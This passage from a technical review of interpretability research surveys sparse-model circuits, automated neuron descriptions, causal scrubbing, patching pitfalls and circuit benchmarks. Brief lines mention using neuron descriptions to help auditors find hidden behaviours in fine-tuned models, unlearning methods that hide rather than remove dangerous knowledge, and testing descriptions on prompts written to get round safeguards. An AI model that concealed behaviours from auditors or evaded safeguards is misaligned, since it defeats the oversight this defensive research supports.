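A second task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is a list within a list. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels (759, 826 and 1711), and head 125 in layer 2 adds them up in its value channel 12. The head's query is nearly zero, so it attends equally to every token and computes an average:

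$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens so far and $v_j$ is high at an opening bracket. The head writes this average, which signals depth, to residual channel 1249. In layer 4, head 80 uses it as a query (channel 4). Head 80 has an attention sink, a constant in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention when all the scores are low. It therefore writes to channel 1079, which favours `]]`, only if the depth signal is strong enough.

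Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Let $v_j$ be 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list and 0.2 for a nested one, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.1, so it looks flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list makes the list look nested.

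Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes from the circuit, and the complete model made both. It answered `]` for long nested lists, and it answered `]]` for a flat list when a comment contained extra brackets. These correct predictions are stronger evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because nobody had used such inputs to find it.

The published diagram is less complete than the one for quotes. It omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have 1,217 edges between them. The researchers rescaled two nodes by hand to compensate. They argue that the missing parts mostly amplify an existing signal, but warn that rescaling can hide superposition.

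### Remembering a variable's type

If a program has set the variable `current` to `set()`, a later line may continue `current.add`, but if the variable was set to an empty string, the line may continue `current +=`. Head 73 in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or the empty string. At the later line, head 26 in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key to find that position, and copies the type from it. As in an induction circuit, one head labels a position so that a later head can find it. The researchers are less sure of this account. The circuit's seven attention channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

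Each of these three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and the group chose them because they looked simple.

### Size, capability and cost

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary dense model with the same loss on training text. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, because there are more places those weights can go. The researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training improved prediction but generally enlarged the circuits.

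Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors multiply numbers in solid blocks, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but never close it, and consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

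### Circuits that pruning creates

Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), raised doubts about the pruning. Drori trained two-layer models on children's stories, and the sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, the advantage was smaller and one of the three sparse models lacked it.

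Drori then pruned a model for a nonsensical task. After "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is", and after the same words about Rita it had to predict "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. Predicting "he" or "she", which the model had learned, needed about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to freeze can evidently produce some behaviour that the model doesn't have.

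Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. One used a head that attended equally to all tokens, although in the full model the same head attended mainly to the name. Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. In another test, the model had to finish sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many did, and they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

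Normalisation explains some of this. Freezing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales up whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can decide the output. When Drori held the normalisation constants at their original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another. A commenter on the post suggested using an algorithm to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unused nodes, which the commenter's group had already adopted in its work on splitting up a model's weights.

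Drori set unused nodes to zero, while the OpenAI group replaced them with average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit also predicted the full model's answers on new kinds of input, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed. The sixteenfold difference in size is more open to doubt, because it depends on pruning alone and nobody inspected most of the circuits behind it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing unused activations with values from random texts.

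Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in MLP layers rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe where in the text the predictions changed. A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places it covered undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. It also had to cover no more than half of the text and hold reliably on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that passed. The figure was 9.6% for Drori's sparse model, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no description that passed.

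### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$ and a decoder $g_i$ that translate between the two residual streams:

$$f_i(h_i^{\text{dense}}) \approx h_i^{\text{sparse}}, \qquad g_i(h_i^{\text{sparse}}) \approx h_i^{\text{dense}}$$

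Training also requires that a forward pass which starts in one model and switches to the other through a bridge gives nearly the same output as the dense model.

The researchers gave both models a string with a double quote. They computed how the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the quote were single, then used the bridge to apply that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model treat `return True` more like `while True`, which needs a colon, but the effect was weaker. These edits show that the dense model uses a direction for quote type, but not that it finds the opening quote with one head and one key channel.

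### Do readable models tell us about models in use?

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models share common circuit patterns. If so, researchers could catalogue the patterns in readable models, perhaps ones as capable as GPT-3, and look for them in leading models. Their best evidence is that dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists, but any mechanism that dilutes the count over a long text would fail there, not only the one found in the sparse model. They also found that sparse and dense models struggle with much the same tokens, but this is a similarity in behaviour and could come from the data.

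Sparse models are likely to use different circuits from dense ones. Fixing the attention weights was enough to replace one algorithm with another in the small networks that add modulo 59, and banning most connections is a much larger change. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose steps in simple logical proofs. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer and type and compared the ten highest-scoring groups. The overlap between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups chosen at random. The overlap between attention heads was 0.666, but it fell to 0.028 when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. In a pair of examples they examined closely, the two models followed the same broad route from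 reading to output but used different components.

A circuit found in a sparse model is a hypothesis about how a dense model works, and researchers still have to test it in the dense model. The dense model may follow the same broad steps even when it uses different units.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used a readable model to study how neurons acquire several meanings. Their model limits active neurons instead of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 in each layer to be active at a time. When they trained a smaller, ordinary MLP layer to imitate one of these layers, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Superposition would look like this, but the experiment forced the compression, so it can't show that ordinary training also produces such mixing.

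Other researchers start with the trained model they want to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B until it used only 0.44% of its possible attention links between tokens, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in models fine-tuned this way had up to 100 times fewer edges. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote each weight matrix of GPT-2 small as a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. After some fine-tuning, the rewritten model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights. The rewritten model needed less than 1% as much text. However, about a third of the weights remained in both models, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models.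 In larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues compared circuits after rewriting only one matrix.

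## How many neurons of a large language model can be described

Each circuit described so far explains how a model handles one kind of prompt, often one that researchers chose because it looked simple. To explain whatever a model writes next, researchers would need descriptions of all its neurons in advance. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 altogether. Describing them at ten minutes each would take one person almost 40 years of full-time work.

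### Descriptions that a machine writes and scores

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 received passages marked with one neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Then, given only the description and unmarked text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

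Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 at "ship" in "The train met the ship yesterday" and 0 at the other five words. From the description "ships", a model might guess 10 at "ship" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation between the guesses and the real activations would be 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. From "vehicles", the model would guess 10 at both "train" and "ship", and the correlation would fall to 0.63.

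Cammarata, who started the project, says that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by the group's most generous measure. Anthropic researchers got a similarly poor result that year when they rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Partly because of results like these, much of the field switched to learned features.

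But a neuron with a low score may still have a clear description. GPT-4 may have missed it, or found it and then applied it badly when guessing. In 2024 the research lab Transluce improved both steps and described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers later used these descriptions to trace the Dallas question. On a sample of neurons that people had also described by hand, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automatic descriptions were therefore about as good as the human ones, though neither scored especially high.

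High scores can mislead too. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the resulting features often score about the same on the usual summary measures as features from a trained model. Ordinary text already contains patterns, and even a random unit may respond to some of them in a way that is easy to describe.

### One main job for nine poles in ten

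In the October 2026 essay that reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, Cammarata also reported a preliminary audit of neurons in a language model, Qwen3-32B. Each gated neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, as two "poles", because they can mean different things. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

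The 90% figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the two measure different things in different models. The older figure depends on how well a description predicts activations, while the newer one depends on a judgement about whether the things that activate a pole belong together.

That judgement can vary a lot between people. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who knows this history will see one job that was extended, but someone who saw only the first and last steps might count two unrelated jobs. Someone given only the description "iy" would not predict that the neuron also detects "do it yourself".

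The figures also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool had also listed some unrelated functions for this neuron, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. The essay warns against treating any of these percentages as precise, and says they were included partly because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

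Cammarata is right that, for the dispute over superposition, the reason different things share a neuron matters more than the exact proportion of neurons with a single clear meaning. For explaining a model's outputs, the proportion matters more, because a description is useful if it predicts what the neuron will do, whatever the reason for the neuron's meanings. The essay's audit did not measure how well descriptions predict this.

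### Keeping the strongest activations

The companion paper did measure it. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the model and the paper are public, so other groups can check the results, and one has started to.

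Tigges and colleagues first tested whether most activations can be ignored. In each layer, the experts (small MLPs) selected to process a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss on ordinary text by 2.9%.

A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the probability of the right token would typically fall by about 6%. Tigges and colleagues call the effect on the model's abilities modest. However, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, when discussing sparse autoencoders, that a small rise in loss can mean a lot of damage. The lower the loss is, the more training it takes to lower it further, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq prefers to measure the damage by how much training a model would need to reach the damaged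 model's loss. In the small model whose weights Braun and colleagues split into pieces, a rise of 4.8% was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training. That figure can't be applied to a model 500 times larger, but it is a reason not to treat 2.9% as negligible without a similar conversion.

The test does support a narrower point. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This makes description easier, because a label has to cover only about 6% of a neuron's activations. The finding also partly addresses an older concern that a label may not explain a neuron's weak activations, as happened with the curve detector 3b:379 in InceptionV1. If weak activations have little effect in a language model, a label's failure to explain them matters less.

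### Sorting activations by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, rather than relying only on whether the texts that activate the neuron look alike. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. A neuron that responds to two kinds of text has a single mode if, in both cases, the same earlier neurons activate it and it affects the same later neurons.

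Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Counting modes this way is better than asking a judge whether two topics are related, because it relies on the network's own connections. The count still depends on how similar two circuits must be to fall into the same mode. The paper also accepts that some neurons are polysemantic, and claims that their important activations have a few functions that a short description can capture.

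Language-model agents wrote the descriptions. They could run experiments on a neuron as well as read the texts that activate it most, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had only read the texts. The researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways.

The easiest test was detection, in which a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages. This comparison is easy because almost any description that gets the topic roughly right will pass. For the Colorado neuron, "places in the American West" would probably do nearly as well as "Colorado" unless the test included passages about Utah and Wyoming.

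Simulation was harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, which raised the loss, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. The score compares how much of the damage this repaired with the most that could have been repaired:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

In the range of strong activations, the guesses achieved 73% of the best possible repair. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would undo 0.008 of this, a score of 73% means that the guesses undid about 0.0058, or 58% of the whole damage. This measure is still more useful than the correlation that OpenAI used, because a wrong guess counts against the description only to the extent that it changes the model's predictions.

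Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to do with a wrong description. However, like feature visualisation in image models, the method tests only a neuron's strongest activations, and if a neuron had two functions, a description of just one would pass.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

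All these descriptions start from what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, instead looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output.

A neuron always writes along the same vector $w_{\text{out}}$, so the question is what that vector means to the rest of the model. Direct logit attribution would take its dot product with each token's vector $u_t$, which ignores everything the later layers do. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens instead. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how it works: nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer moves in response, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, and the neuron's effect on token $t$ is

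$$\text{score}_t = u_t \cdot \big(J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}\big), \qquad J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x_\ell}$$

The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores when its activation is positive, and those with the lowest scores when its activation is negative.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, promotes the output "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, it would look as arbitrary as a neuron for cats and cars. Its activation is negative on both prompts. Its automatic description, which is based on what activates it, does not mention the name.

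Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's 90%, since a neuron with a single clear output can still respond to many unrelated inputs. Their result covers only what a neuron adds, such as "John", and a full explanation must also cover when the neuron adds it. The John neuron is also only three layers from the end of the model, where one would expect neurons to correspond to particular words. Neurons in the middle of the model are harder to describe, because the J-lens can show a meaning only if some token expresses it.

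Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If each layer used its own code, as researchers had suspected, they would have to work out every direction's meaning again at each step of a circuit.

Shone and Dunlap's third result is that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which is one reason people thought facts were unreadable. Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are spread out, but the model seems to recall a fact by several paths at once, each of which makes sense. That fits the Dallas question, where the neurons for Texas, for capitals and for "Austin" each contributed to the answer. But "related" is a generous standard, since neurons for passwords, hackers, software and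 English first names would all count as related to John the Ripper. A stricter test would give a judge only the neurons' meanings and ask which of several similar facts the model was recalling.

The descriptions also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also helped to explain methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

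### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The families cover very different size ranges, so the last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the growth each time a model doubles in size.

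| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | about 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | about 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | about 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | about 1.2× |

These numbers are far larger than the 200 or so neurons that were enough for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but the results don't conflict because the tests were different. The verb test covered only a choice between two verbs, with all the other neurons replaced by averages, whereas the larger numbers are for the model's whole prediction on any text, with the other neurons replaced by zeros. Most of the 286,000 neurons may have nothing to do with the particular word someone wants to explain.

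Part of the rise may also come from how the limit is defined. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. The limit is 0.087 for a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for a loss of 2.0. By Bushnaq's argument, each 0.01 of loss also represents more training in the better model. A fixed percentage is therefore a stricter limit for large models than for small ones. It would be interesting to see the same table with the limit expressed as lost training.

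The post's title overstates its results. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model uses, not how many of them make sense, and plans a separate study of the 90% figure. A model could use 286,000 neurons on every token even if all of them were perfectly readable. The number used does affect how useful the descriptions are, however. If 2–4% of neurons are not understood, as in Cammarata's audit, one would expect 5 to 10 such neurons among the 257 that Arora and colleagues traced for the Dallas question, but about 5,700 to 11,400 among the 286,000 used on every token.

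The group also corrected Goodfire's figure for sparsity. Besides the experts chosen for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When its neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in Tigges and colleagues' test, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model stayed within the same limit with only 12% of them, so it is still sparse by this measure.

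### The choice of model and texts

Studying a mixture-of-experts model may also have made the neurons easier to describe than those of a dense model. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens as each token passes through a smaller share of the experts.

The router that assigns tokens to experts may explain some of this. If it sends an expert mostly words from legal documents, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in legal words, whatever their weights are. To test this, inneratom-ai regrouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models, using a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where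 the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed. Dense and mixture-of-experts models seem about equally readable to Cammarata.

Another objection concerns the texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but argues that the value of a description lies in what it predicts about unfamiliar situations. People want to look inside models largely because models sometimes do unexpected and harmful things, and those things may happen on inputs unlike ordinary text. The post suggests trying the descriptions on:

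- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- strings of random words, and rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that get special emphasis late in training
- prompts written to get round a model's safeguards

It also proposes that an explanation should help you predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. Detection against random passages doesn't meet that standard, because the judge may succeed just by noticing the passage's topic.

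The descriptions may be less accurate for the kinds of text on this list. The introduction to the first Anthropic study cites a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset used to produce them. However, Goodfire's agents wrote texts that went beyond anything in a very large corpus, so their descriptions do not just summarise the examples the agents started with. Nobody has yet published scores for these kinds of text.

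### "Less than 0.01%"

The essay drew both praise and criticism well before the paper with the measurements appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford University, by contrast, thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

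Potts's objection is weaker now that the companion paper has replaced part of the hunch with tests, but Hilton's is as strong as before. The 0.01% figure is hard to check without knowing what it is a percentage of, but it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because someone can label most of a model's neurons and still not know how they work together. For example, labelling single neurons in the small networks for modular addition would not have revealed the algorithm.

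*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are. This may be the most important question for anyone who hopes to explain a whole model. If most of what a model computes can be read neuron by neuron, better descriptions and more computing power will explain much of it, but even perfect descriptions of single neurons would not explain the parts that exist only in sums over many neurons.

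### Attention heads

These audits all cover neurons in MLP layers, not attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has only 1,024 heads, far fewer than its neurons, but each head does much more than a neuron. A neuron outputs one number along one fixed vector, so a description can be scored by how well it predicts that number. A head in this model can read from any earlier position and write in 128 independent directions, so a description would have to predict both where the head reads and what it copies from there.

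The cases described earlier include only partial equivalents. Researchers can score every head in a model for one behaviour, such as induction, but the score doesn't measure anything else the head does. The study of copy suppression comes closest to Goodfire's simulation test, but it covered only one head of GPT-2 small and relied on that head's real attention weights.

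## How the explanations are tested and how well they do

Researchers can score a description of one neuron by how well it predicts that neuron's activation. An explanation of a whole behaviour also covers how units work together, which scores for single units don't test. Most tests of such explanations build on the idea that if a circuit is right, changing anything it treats as irrelevant should not change the output.

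### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Ablation can show whether the units outside a circuit matter, but not what the units inside it represent. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of both. It replaces a unit's activation with that unit's activation on another input that shares the fact the unit is thought to represent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform just as well.

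Suppose a small network gets three numbers and has to output "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that unit A represents whether the first number is above 3, unit B does the same for the second number, unit C is irrelevant, and a last unit combines A and B. To test this on the input (5, 1, 7), the procedure does the following:

1. It gives A its activation from a random input whose first number is also above 3, such as (9, 8, 2).
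2. It gives B its activation from a random input whose second number is also 3 or less, such as (0, 2, 4).
3. It gives C its activation from any input at all.
4. It lets the last unit compute its output from this mixture.

The network should still output "yes". In a deeper network the procedure works backwards from the output and makes every swap that the hypothesis allows, all at once. The score compares the resulting loss with the model's normal loss and with the loss when the right answers are shuffled:

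$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Another head checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening one.

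| What the hypothesis specifies | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check, and where the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| What the three heads check, and where the nesting head gets its information | 84% |
| All of this | 72% |

The most detailed hypothesis scored lowest. It also allowed the most swaps, so a single output could depend on up to 51 different strings. A vague hypothesis tends to score higher because it makes fewer claims that testing could prove wrong, so a score means little unless you know how much the hypothesis specified.

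The simple account of induction heads did poorly on the same test. In this account, the keys carry the previous token, and the queries and values carry only the current one. It recovered only 35% of the performance on web text where repeating a phrase is likely to help. The researchers raised the figure to 86% by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting its queries and values use some output from the first layer, and treating three first-layer heads separately. This fits Elhage and colleagues' correction to their own account. The simple account gets the main idea right but leaves out much of what the heads do on ordinary text.

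A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis right. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the swaps can't show which of them a unit detects. A hypothesis can also score higher by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, because the swaps then scramble those heads. Redwood proposes letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the result most.

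Few researchers have adopted the method. In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote it, said this was because the method is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field doesn't pay much attention to whether its explanations are faithful. Shlegeris thinks the explanations look bad because they really are unimpressive, and that nobody has ever produced a very faithful one for anything but a toy model. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after these results. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had done quite well on the same kind of test.

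### Patching through a pathway the model does not use

Activation patching can change the answer in the expected way, suggesting that the patched part carries the information, even when it doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole unit.

Take a layer with two numbers, $(u, w)$. The number $u$ is 1 for one kind of sentence and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the model reads it. The number $w$ does affect the output, but on real sentences it is always 0. A researcher runs the model on a sentence with activation $(-1, 0)$ and patches in the component along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a sentence with activation $(1, 0)$:

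$$(-1,0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot v - (-1,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The patch used the information in $u$ to set $w$ to 1, and this changed the output. Only the patch connected $u$ to $w$, so the experiment does not show that the model reads the kind of sentence from this direction, though it seems to. The model may normally get this information from somewhere else.

Patching $u$ and $w$ separately would reveal the problem, since neither has any effect alone. The risk is greatest when a program searches for whichever direction makes patching succeed, because a direction like this one meets that criterion. In distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, a researcher proposes an algorithm, and gradient descent looks for directions in the model that respond to patching as the algorithm's variables should.

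According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model gets its answer when nobody is patching it.

### A benchmark for the methods

Most groups test their own method on tasks they chose themselves, so it is hard to tell which methods are better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with public leaderboards. The tasks are choosing the right name in a sentence, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 small gets 92%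 of the name sentences right but at most 10% on any of the other tasks, so there is little behaviour to explain on those tasks. The final ranking uses a private test set, which for the name task contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

One part of the benchmark asks methods to find circuits. Because faithfulness depends so much on a circuit's size, each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

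$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is more useful for explaining a model, because it increases with any departure from what the model does, including doing the task better. For example, a method with a faithfulness of 0.6 over half of the range and 1.4 over nearly all the rest has a CPR of about 1.0, the same as for circuits that match the model exactly, but its CMD is about 0.4 instead of 0.

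Both integrals run over the proportion of connections on a linear scale, so circuits with more than half of the model's connections make up half of the range. Nobody could understand a circuit that large. A method that found an excellent circuit with 1% of the connections would still score poorly unless its larger circuits were good too.

The methods that did best at finding circuits either estimate each component's effect from gradients or train a set of switches that turn components on and off. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task, to check directly whether a method ranks the true connections above the others. This is a much better test than faithfulness, but it works only on models built for the purpose.

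The other part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model represents a given variable. DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain entries of the model's hidden vectors, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, though they are not MLP neurons. The comparison favours DAS because it learns from examples of the variable it is looking for, while an autoencoder learns its features without being told which variable will be tested.

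In November 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reported on a round of new entries. Combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. For finding variables, the large improvements came from replacing linear maps with non-linear ones. I am more cautious about these improvements because a more flexible map has more ways to create a connection that the model itself doesn't use.

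*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to published circuits and found that they fell short of an ideal circuit in various ways. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model, so these circuits included many unnecessary connections.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits in one small network

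Several explanations that contradict one another could, in principle, pass all these tests. To find out how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to try every possibility. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

One study ran every possible part of a network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

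It is easy to see how one neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation depends on the two inputs like this:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
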